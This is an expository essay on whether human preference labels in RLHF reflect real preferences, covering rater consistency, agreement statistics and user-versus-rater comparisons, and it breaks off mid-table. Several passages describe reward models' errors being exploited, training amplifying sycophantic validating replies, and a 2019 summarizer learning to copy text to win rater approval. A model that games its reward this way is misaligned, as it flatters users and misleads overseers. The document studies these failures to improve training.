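A rater who reads everything and works alone may still have no view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers put great effort into combining raters' answers without checking whether those answers express preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated replies. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types, using examples from people who scored the same reply more than once in PRISM, the dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries.

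- A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no preference but has to enter something. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- A constructed preference is a view that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other.
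- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task or the rater's reading of it. A reply that merely repeated the user's words got 1 and 47, and the 47 suggests that the rater hadn't looked.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, even if these aren't fully settled. The example is a reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, which got 63 and 85.

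Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A developer can show a rater the same item again later, the same content in different words, the same two answers in the opposite order, or different items that involve the same value. Judgments that change on exact repeats suggest non-attitudes, and judgments that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences.

They applied the tests of repetition and wording to existing data. In PRISM they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of the cases that differed this much, 44 were exact repeats, and they classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. These proportions don't apply to repeats with smaller shifts. The classification also depends on the content.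 A shift on a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to prefer, but a bored rater would have produced the same scores.

The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. On three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

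On average, the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. Part of the pattern could also come from the scale, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters also removes their leniency, so a developer that wants to know what the public considers harmful might be excluding people who are relaxed about most of these requests and answer a bit erratically because they don't care very much.

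Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain all of the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and judge unambiguous items steadily. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't easily screen for it when hiring and has to measure it during the work.

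They concede that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. Many of the comparisons in preference training are like this. Choosing between two answers may also be steadier than scoring one. A rater who scores answer A at 80 and answer B at 30 could change either score by 20 points and still choose A. The worry is greatest for close calls about values, such as whether a reply on a political question is neutral enough.

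### Signs and remedies

| Problem | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Times bunch up at the limit, and raters change their choices when they have longer | Longer limits, or references that raters can check quickly |
| Choosing at random | Choices change on repeated pairs | Hidden repeats |
| Favouring one side of the screen | The choice follows the position | Repeats in reversed order |
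| Picking the worse answer on purpose | Consistent choices, but wrong on obvious pairs | Pairs with one plainly broken answer, and a cap on each rater's share of the data |
| Having a chatbot do the work | Very short times, and similar comments from different raters | Spot checks, and enough paid time to do the work honestly |
| No opinion | Large swings on repeated, trivial items | A "cannot judge" option |
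| Sensitivity to wording | Different ratings for equivalent items | Several wordings, or a clearer question |
| A different understanding of "helpful" | None in repeated items | Interviews with raters, or a narrower definition |

Repeating earlier pairs is a better check on a rater's attention when the two answers swap sides. If a developer repeats 20 pairs this way, a rater who chooses at random will pick the same answer as before in at least 15 of them only about 2% of the time, while a rater who is 90% consistent will do so about 99% of the time. A rater who always clicks on the left will never match, but would match every time if the sides stayed the same. A saboteur who reliably picks the worse answer would look perfect either way, so the developer also needs some pairs where one answer is obviously broken, such as one that stops mid-sentence. Using pairs on which people can reasonably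 differ would penalize raters for their opinions.

A "cannot judge" option needs more care than it seems to. WebGPT's contractors could mark two answers "equally good", and OpenAI trained on this as if each answer had won half the time. For such a label, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

which is smallest when the two rewards are equal. That is right if the rater finds the answers equally good. But if a rater who doesn't know the eviction deadline clicks "equally good" for want of anything better, training pulls the rewards for the right and the wrong deadline together. "Equal" and "cannot judge" should therefore be separate buttons, and the developer should leave the second kind of label out of training and send the pair to somebody who knows.

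Raters may use such a button too much. WebGPT's contractors could also flag a question as senseless and skip the comparison, but Nakano and colleagues removed this option towards the end because they felt contractors were overusing it. Raters who have no opinion still won't have one if the option is removed, so it seems better to keep it and look into raters who use it far more than others do on the same pairs.

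A developer can test whether a time limit matters by giving one group of raters a few hundred comparisons at the usual limit and a similar group the same comparisons with three times as long. If the share choosing each answer hardly changes, the extra time is a waste of money for that kind of request. Raters could easily need the extra time for eviction letters but not for poems.

Asking raters to write something before they choose also makes skimming harder. On OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors have to summarize what they think the user wants before they rate the replies, as Cox reported from the internal guides. A reviewer can tell from a bad summary that the rater misunderstood the request, but can't tell that from a choice between A and B alone. However, a tired contractor might ask a chatbot to write the summary.

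Changing the interface can also help. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to split two answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between matching claims. In a test, 160 people each judged five pairs of answers with it and five with an ordinary side-by-side view. They chose the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% without it, but took 18 seconds longer on average with the new one. When the researchers excluded the participants who had been most certain of their choices, the gain rose to 6.4 points.

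An improvement of 4.7 points is worth having. A majority vote among three people using the ordinary view would be correct about 67% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so the interface did nearly as well as hiring two more raters. But "correct" meant matching crowdworkers' labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data, so the participants may have become better at predicting another rater instead of better at judging. The extra 18 seconds could also account for some of the gain, since nobody using the ordinary view had to slow down.

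Shi and colleagues say the design doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, which require reading the text as a whole. The design could put the two eviction deadlines side by side, so that a rater would at least see that they differ. It would help much less in deciding which of two replies to an exhausted nurse sounds kinder.

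## Measuring agreement between raters and developers

A developer that wants raters to judge as it would can test this directly by having its researchers label some of the same comparisons, ideally without seeing the raters' choices, and counting how often the two groups agree. This is the right test for what Coyne calls extension, where the developer's own judgement is the standard. It provides only indirect evidence about users or the public, because researchers may misread them as badly as raters do.

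### Counting matches

The agreement rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a researcher and a rater both judge 100 pairs of answers. They both pick a winner in 80 pairs, and agree on 64 of those. In the other 20, one picks a winner and the other calls the answers equal. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) left ties out, which here would give 80% agreement. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues counted such a pair as half a match, which would give 74%. Counting it as a mismatch would give 64%.

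The number of options matters even more. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to pick the best of four texts, while the later projects compared texts in pairs. Two people choosing at random will match a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. If random choices spread evenly over $k$ options and the agreement rate is $a$, it is

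$$\kappa = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Corrected for chance, an agreement rate of 63% on pairs becomes (0.63 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.26. It is as if the two judges always matched on 26% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. A rate of 38% with four options becomes (0.38 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.17. The correction assumes that judges choose each option equally often, which is fair when the developer shuffles the order of the answers. This assumption fails for rare labels such as a category of harm, so BeaverTails' figures don't belong in the same table.

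The table gives the main figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2019 and 2022, with chance-corrected agreement in brackets.

| Source | What people compared | Options | Rater and developer | Two developers | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Ziegler and colleagues, main text | Cheerful story continuations | 4 | 38% (0.17) | about 60% (0.47) | – |
| The same, appendix | Cheerful story continuations | 4 | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) | 38% (0.17) |
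| 2019, Ziegler and colleagues, main text | Summaries of Reddit posts | 4 | 46% (0.28) | about 60% (0.47) | – |
| The same, appendix | Summaries of Reddit posts | 4 | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) | 46% (0.28) |
| 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, one subset | Summaries of Reddit posts | 2 | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) | 69% (0.37) |
| 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, training data | Summaries of Reddit posts | 2 | 73% (0.46) | – | 72% (0.44) |
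| 2021, Nakano and colleagues | Answers with references | 2 | 74% (0.48) | – | 73% (0.46) |
| 2022, InstructGPT | Answers to customers' requests | 2 | – | – | 73% (0.45) |
| 2022, Bai and colleagues | Chat replies | 2 | 63% (0.26) | – | – |

The 2019 paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between authors and raters, but its appendix gives the same two numbers as the rates between one rater and another. The appendix is probably right, because those numbers have the smallest margins of error there, and the project had far more data on pairs of raters, since the authors labeled only 100 comparisons per task. In both versions, the raters matched the authors much less often than the authors matched each other.

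Anthropic's 63% comes from about 320 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was poor, because their preference model (their term for a reward model) did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Their raters had not passed any test of agreement, which may explain some of the gap between Anthropic's figure and OpenAI's.

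None of these rates should be compared with 100%, because people don't always agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Where the first preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29. A switch to "about the same" didn't count as a match, which lowers the rate somewhat, but a developer could hardly expect a rater to predict these people's choices much better than their own earlier choices did.

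### What agreement among raters leaves open

The figure for InstructGPT shows how often two raters matched each other, not how often they matched OpenAI. Suppose that on every pair, 84% of raters would choose the same answer. Two raters will then match about 73% of the time, whatever the developer prefers. A developer who always sides with the majority will match a rater 84% of the time, and one who always sides with the minority will match 16% of the time. The second developer is unlikely, but raters could easily share a preference that the developer holds only sometimes. If every rater picks the longer answer, for example, the raters agree perfectly, but they match the developer only as often as the developer prefers the longer answer.

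Raters can also agree more with an expert than with each other. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an independent expert relabeled 120 items. The expert's chance-corrected agreement with individual crowd workers averaged 0.65, while the workers' agreement with each other averaged 0.47. This would be expected if the workers broadly shared the expert's view but each made some mistakes of their own.

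Comparing how two groups rank whole models can hide differences in their individual labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that crowd workers' and experts' labels ranked the same models in the same order, but three AI judges matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A reward model learns from individual labels, so a developer needs to measure agreement on those rather than rely on matching rankings.

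### The model that learned to copy

OpenAI's 2019 project to train GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles is the best-documented case of raters and developers wanting different things. The project used about 60,000 labels per task. Raters working through Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four summaries. They were told to look for a useful summary that accurately gave the important points and made sense on its own, and to treat a summary as bad if it included information that wasn't in the text. The instructions didn't cover copying.

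The raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the human reference summaries by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and by 84% to 16% on news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The raters also preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human summaries, by 97% to 3%, and to the trained model's summaries, by 55% to 45%.

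Accuracy plausibly explains part of the raters' preference for copying, since a copied sentence is usually still true and the instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and found 26 accurate, compared with six before training. But they saw that accuracy couldn't explain why raters preferred copying to human writing, and concluded that there was "a mismatch between the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn" and what raters evaluated. Copying is quick to spot, so raters who mainly check for it work faster.

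The quality checks were poorly suited to catching this. Scale hid test questions among the real ones and took the answers from comparisons where several trusted raters had agreed. It only sometimes checked against the authors' labels as well. If the trusted raters looked for copying too, the test would have kept the freelancers who did the same. OpenAI also fed labels into training as they arrived, so a bad rater's choices could reach the model before Scale noticed the rater. As the model changed, its summaries stopped resembling the ones in the test questions, so raters could spot the tests.

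The final evaluation used raters from the same company with the same instructions, so it repeated the error. The paper calls this kind of evaluation "perilous" and includes samples so that readers can judge for themselves.

The human summaries may be part of the problem, at least for news. Stiennon and colleagues later found that their own, better-supervised raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary. The raters' choices were reasonable. In the 20 of 143 cases where the preference was strongest, the researchers found that 13 references left out a key point and ten contained something that wasn't in the article. The references were highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline.

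The Reddit result is harder to excuse, because copying did poorly there with the later raters. The comparison is imperfect, since the later project filtered out very short human summaries, but the change in raters seems the more likely reason for most of the difference.

### Closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch. They first compared many summaries themselves, then discussed disagreements with a few raters, and then wrote instructions for everyone else. During paid training, new raters immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and why, for some comparisons. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

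OpenAI also changed how raters worked. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed summaries that were clear only to someone who had already read the post, a fault that a rater checking for copied sentences would miss. Raters then marked their choice on a nine-point confidence scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so OpenAI could compare raters and show them where they differed. It kept in touch with raters through a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. OpenAI collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them before training.

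In most batches, the researchers included comparisons between the starting model's summaries and human ones. Raters chose the human summary about as often over time. A change would have suggested that their standards were drifting.

On the subset that researchers had labeled most heavily, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Given those margins of error, the difference doesn't show that raters agreed with researchers more than researchers agreed with each other. Over the whole training set, the estimated agreement between raters and researchers was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

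Voting helped further. Where enough raters had judged the same pair, taking the most common choice among three of them raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater were right 72% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a vote of three would be right with probability

$$0.72^2 \times (3 - 2\times 0.72) \approx 0.81$$

so the vote achieved a bit over half of the possible gain. Raters must have tended to miss on the same pairs, either because those pairs were hard for everybody or because the raters shared some habit. OpenAI still collected only one label for most comparisons, since three raters on one pair could have labeled three pairs.

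The copying also stopped. The larger of the new models overlapped with the original posts slightly less after preference training than before it. Supervision of the raters can't fully explain this, because the model was first trained to imitate human summaries. In the 2019 project, that step alone had cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%.

### Random error and systematic bias

An agreement rate of 73% leaves 27% of labels in dispute, and the damage depends on whether those disputes have a pattern. Take random error first. Suppose a share $p$ of careful raters would choose answer A, and that each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the answers contain. A label for A comes either from somebody who meant A and didn't slip, or from somebody who meant B and did:

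$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so the better answer still wins. If $p$ is 80% and a fifth of the labels flip, A's share falls to 68% and the gap in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. The developer can compensate by collecting more labels. For a close pair, it needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many to identify the majority as reliably, or 2.8 times when $e$ is 0.2.

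If raters disagree with developers on half of the comparisons, the labels carry no information about which output developers prefer, and above half, the order reverses. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes an accidental full reversal. While the researchers were asleep, a bug flipped the sign of the reward and of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raters had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so by morning the model wrote only sexually explicit text.

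Experiments support the claim that random error does limited harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a growing share of training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. It fell close to guessing, at 53%, only when all the labels were random. Accuracy dropped more on difficult chat questions and reasoning than on safety.

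A developer that knows the flip rate can even correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives a version of the DPO loss that does this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as given}) - e\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels, but random error averages out only with enough labels. The handbook puts real noise at between 5% and 20%. Using one flip rate for the whole dataset is a simplification, because raters disagree more on complex and ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out. The paper also warns that reward models can memorize wrong labels, and that the chatbot then exploits the resulting errors.

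Systematic bias doesn't average out at all. Suppose raters give a bonus $b$ to any answer with some feature, such as copied sentences. Let $f$ be 1 for an answer that has the feature and 0 for one that doesn't. The probability that a rater chooses A becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + b\,(f_A - f_B)\big)$$

Suppose A is a summary in the model's own words and B is a copied one. The developer thinks A is better by 0.5, which means a careful rater would choose it 62% of the time. If raters add 0.9 for copying, the gap becomes −0.4 and they choose A only 40% of the time, so the preferred summary is now B. Collecting a million more labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of −0.4 more precise.

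A much smaller bias can matter once training begins. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress, for instance after hours of reading about abuse, so that they favour replies offering instant validation. They present this effect as a hypothesis and haven't measured it, but their arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share. If 20% of labels come from raters under stress, and stress makes them 15 points more likely to choose the validating reply, the overall share of choices for that reply rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap rises from zero to 0.12.

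The chatbot then trains on that reward, with the drift penalty $\beta$ holding it near its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, a reward gap of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

$$e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

where this $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the odds rise 11-fold. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer before training, it now writes the validating one 92% of the time, although only 53% of the labels favoured it. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, and an answer has other features that affect its reward. The direction is still clear. Random error shrinks the gaps between rewards, so training has less to work with, whereas a bias creates a gap that training goes looking for.

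Hiring more people from the same place doesn't help much either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 under shared conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 figure is also illustrative. Correlation within groups affects how precisely the developer can estimate the average choice, but it doesn't change the slant.

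Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same mechanism for answers that endorse what the user already believes. Roughly, training makes such answers more common if the starting model's agreeing answers earn more reward on average than its other answers. These reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and caused drift in every setup. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which works only for a bias the developer has identified.

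A simple test can help find a bias that raters don't share with developers. Random errors pull the raters' choices towards an even split, so if developers choose the longer answer 55% of the time, careless raters should choose it between 50% and 55% of the time. Raters who choose it 70% of the time must like length more than the developers do. In figures published by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers' choices matched the rule "pick the summary that copies more" 62% of the time, and the raters' choices matched it 58% of the time. For "pick the longer summary", the figures were 56% and 54%. The raters were nearer to 50% in both cases, which looks like carelessness or difficulty and gives no sign of the 2019 problem.

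### When developers disagree among themselves

Agreement between developers limits how often raters can match them. If two researchers match on 73% of pairs, even a perfect rater, who always picks the answer most researchers would pick, can't match an individual researcher every time. The rate depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If researchers split 84 to 16 on every pair, the perfect rater matches an individual researcher 84% of the time. If they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the rate is only 73%. Any result in the 70s could therefore be close to the best possible, and a hiring test with a 75% cutoff may require more agreement than researchers have with each other.

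This is a good reason to compare raters with a panel of developers and not just one. It also helps to look at all three kinds of agreement together. Take a pair on which a share $p$ of raters and a share $q$ of developers would choose A. Writing out the chance of a match within each group and between them, and simplifying, gives

$$\frac{\text{two raters} + \text{two developers}}{2} - \text{rater and developer} = (p-q)^2$$

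Averaged over many pairs, the left side measures how far apart the two groups are, with their internal disagreements removed. A similar formula holds for four options. Using the appendix's figures, the 2019 project scores 0.06 on story continuations, within the margin of error, and about 0.16 on Reddit summaries, well outside it. The raters and researchers differed most clearly on the task where the model learned to copy. For the 2020 training data, the score is roughly zero if we use the researchers' agreement rate from the smaller subset. Careless raters also produce a positive score, because their choices move closer to an even split, so a high score is a reason to look for a bias but doesn't prove there is one.

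Researchers can settle many of their disagreements by talking. In the 2020 project, they agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time after discussing the comparison. Discussion probably helped because someone had often missed a detail that the others could point out, but some of the rise may also be deference to whoever argued best. A developer could check for this by having the researchers label the same pairs again, privately, a few weeks later.

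Other disagreements are about which qualities of a summary matter more. In one Reddit post from the 2020 data, a bride whose mother had left when she was 14 was dreading shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law. Her bridal party was also causing trouble. One summary covered both problems but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four raters chose the first and three the second. They could have split this way without being careless, because the instructions ranked accuracy above some other qualities but gave no firm rule for trading them off.

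Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters an easier question in such cases, such as what is wrong with each summary rather than which one is best. Two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both faults are real. The developer then has to decide how to weigh the faults, and should do so before marking any rater wrong. If its own researchers remain split after discussing a pair, the developer has no single judgement for raters to follow, so a rater who picks either answer hasn't made a mistake.

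## Comparing raters with users

Raters who agree with the developer may still choose differently from the users who made the requests. To find out, a developer needs to compare the raters' judgements (third-party labels) with some from the users themselves (first-party labels). Few researchers have collected both for the same chatbot answers, so some of the best evidence comes from search engines and social media.

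### What the request leaves out

A nurse and an accountant may both ask for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their careers. The nurse supports two children and wants to make the present job bearable. The accountant has savings and half hopes somebody will suggest leaving. A rater sees the same words from both and doesn't know why each is asking, what they have already tried, or how much a bad idea would hurt them.

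Even a perfect rater can't always pick the answer the sender would prefer, because people who send the same request can want different answers. If 60% of the people who send a particular request would prefer answer A and 40% would prefer B, a rater who sees only the request can expect to match the sender at most 60% of the time. Measuring how often raters agree with each other doesn't show this limit.

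OpenAI's researchers warned that InstructGPT's labelers were not the users who wrote the prompts, so they could misunderstand what those users meant. Many prompts gave labelers little information. A quarter of those in the reward-model training data had 20 tokens or fewer, about 15 words, and one of the researchers' realistic examples reads, in full, "start with where". Labelers marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts, but that figure leaves out prompts they misread without noticing any ambiguity.

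Public datasets often have the same gap between raters and users. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) takes its requests from two collections of real chatbot conversations, then has three to five independent annotators, rather than the people who made the requests, compare new answers to each. The annotators may search the internet to check facts, but searching doesn't help them find out why someone made a request.

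### Searchers and hired labelers

Search companies have long paid people to judge whether a web page suits somebody else's search. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) describe how Microsoft's search engine Bing checks these labels against the judgments of the searchers themselves. Employees and contractors doing their normal searches, and members of the public, marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time they needed them. This gave Microsoft about 2.5 million pairs of results, from about fifty countries, in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. The team then measured how well other judges predicted those preferences.

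| Judge | Accuracy, relative to typical crowd workers | Cost, relative to typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, trained and closely supervised | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees, mainly search-metrics staff | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | +28% | 1/20 |

The paper doesn't report absolute accuracy. If typical crowd workers agreed with the searcher on 65% of pairs and the gains are proportional, the best crowd workers would agree on 77%, employees on 81% and GPT-4 on 83%. A rater who copied the employees perfectly would then misjudge the searcher's preference on nearly one pair in five.

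Training and supervision closed most of the gap between the best crowd workers and the employees, which more labels alone would not have done. Thomas and colleagues give the example of people who search to reach a particular site. Someone who types a bank's name may want its login page, but a labeler who thinks the person is researching the bank will rate articles about it highly.

GPT-4 outperformed people partly because the team used the searchers' labels to pick its prompt. On a separate public collection, paraphrases of one prompt moved GPT-4's chance-corrected agreement with the original assessors from 0.50 to 0.72, and nobody could have guessed from reading them which would do best. Bing's collection also included descriptions of what each searcher needed, and Thomas and colleagues expect lower accuracy without them.

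The method applies to chatbots better than the percentages do. A company can collect a modest number of careful first-party labels and use them to choose, train and correct its other judges. These labels are very good evidence of what a person wanted, but weaker evidence of whether the answer was true. Somebody looking for a login page knows at once whether they have found it, but a tenant who receives a well-written letter with the wrong deadline does not immediately know that it is wrong. Thomas and colleagues accept that even searchers can be swayed by unreliable results.

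### Authors and readers of emotions

To choose the better reply to an exhausted nurse, a rater has to recognize the exhaustion. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well strangers recognize the emotions in social media posts. They asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload a total of 729 posts they had written and to label each with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27, or as "neutral". Six strangers then labeled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labeled the posts.

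| Who labeled the post | Share of the author's emotions they found | Share of their labels that matched the author's | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers with a similar background | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| Strangers with a different background | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |

These figures are averages across the emotions, and a perfect judge would have an F1 of 1. The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions that authors had reported, but their labels were no more likely to be right than those from a stranger with a similar background. For both people and models, chance-corrected agreement with the author ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

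Raters of chatbot answers should do better than this, because choosing between two replies is easier than picking from 28 labels, and a rater who mistakes grief for sadness will still prefer the gentler reply. The people who wrote the posts were also labeling them up to a year later, so they may have misremembered some of their own feelings. The result matters most when a misreading would change the choice, as when a rater takes a bleak joke for despair and rewards a reply full of helpline numbers. Li and colleagues also found that strangers who were similar to a post's writer had only a small advantage, so recruiting raters who resemble the users would probably help a little.

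### Users and outsiders on the same conversations

Outsiders seem to predict users' views better on practical matters, such as whether a conversation produced a clear goal, than on rapport, style or motivation. In *Substance over Style* (2025), 31 people each talked to five versions of a coaching chatbot and answered 19 questions about every conversation. Three health coaches and an AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read all 155 transcripts and answered the same questions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

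| Subject of the questions | Coaches and users | AI judge and users |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Bond between user and coach | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Motivation | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The coaches' figures use the average of three people, so a single coach would probably have done worse. Gemini did worse than the people in this study, but language models beat the hired people in the search and emotion studies. All these models are now old, and a current one might do better, though it would still have only the transcript to read.

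Users sometimes react to things that outsiders hardly notice. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected 314 conversations between crowd workers and two chatbots, and had three outsiders rate 96 of them as if they were the users. One user, excited about moving out west, gave the conversation 1 out of 5 for preference, while the outsiders' average was 3.67. Both rated the chatbot's empathy at 4, but they differed on whether it talked like the user, which the user scored at 1 and the outsiders at 3.67. Across the dataset, users who felt that the chatbot shared their style liked it much more, with correlations of 0.75 in emotional conversations and 0.67 in informational ones. The outsiders' ratings of style correlated only weakly with users' preferences.

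Outsiders also differ a lot among themselves when they guess. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, asked crowd workers to take the side of someone receiving film recommendations from another person. They estimated how much of the variation in single ratings came from real differences between conversations. For satisfaction the share was 0.30, and for rapport it was 0.15. If one rating has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

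$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With about five raters, the reliability of the average rating comes to 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.47 for rapport. Rapport would need a dozen or so raters to reach 0.69. Even then, the average might be consistent but still wrong, because the people who received the recommendations never rated them. Asking outsiders more detailed questions may not help much either. Their ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system rose and fell together, so the questions measured much the same overall impression.

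Asking raters to choose between two systems doesn't remove the difficulty of judging a user's satisfaction. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of outsiders guessed which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. They gave the same answer 47.4% of the time when they could call a tie, and 65.1% of the time when neither called one. When two people disagree about a choice between two options, only one can be right. If they agree a share $a$ of the time, their average accuracy can't exceed $(1+a)/2$, about 83% here. It could easily be much lower, since they may agree and both be wrong.

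Knowing what the user needs seems to help a judge tell successes from failures. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), AI agents carried out computer tasks for simulated users, who had full descriptions of their needs. Two people who hadn't seen the original task rated the results from the conversation and final answer. Their ratings were closer to an outside AI judge's than to the simulated user's, but the simulated user's ratings separated successes from failures better. A simulated user can't be disappointed in the way a person can, but the comparison still suggests that outsiders can agree with each other because they lack the same information.

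The best counter-evidence comes from a speech translation study, *Ouvia* (2026), in which people rated recordings of their own translated conversations and replacements for dropouts rated conversations they hadn't taken part in. After adjusting for translation quality and other factors, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.009 points, which is easily explained by chance. This is reassuring for qualities that anybody can hear, and it suggests that outsiders aren't generally harsher or kinder than users. But the two groups could still score the same conversation differently, because the averages would match even if half the outsiders rated a point too high and half a point too low.

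Some apparent gaps between users and raters come from differences in the task. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) reports that an evaluation with human reviewers and AI judges favoured a specially trained chatbot called Carebot, while the caregivers who used it rated it no higher overall and more often found its replies too practical. But the reviewers judged single replies to other people's messages, and the caregivers judged whole conversations about their own lives. The main AI judge had also written Carebot's training data, and another AI judge that had not, split evenly between Carebot and its base model. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap arose because the raters were outsiders.

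A cleaner test would have users choose between two answers to their own requests and write a sentence about what they wanted. Raters would then judge the same answers, with one group seeing only the requests and a similar group also seeing the users' sentences. If the second group matched the users much more often, the first group had misunderstood what users wanted, and the developer should collect more context. If the sentences made little difference, the remaining disagreement would be due more to taste or carelessness.

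### Collecting users' own choices

Developers already collect a good deal of feedback from users, and each method records something slightly different.

| Method | What the developer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether somebody liked one answer | No second answer for comparison |
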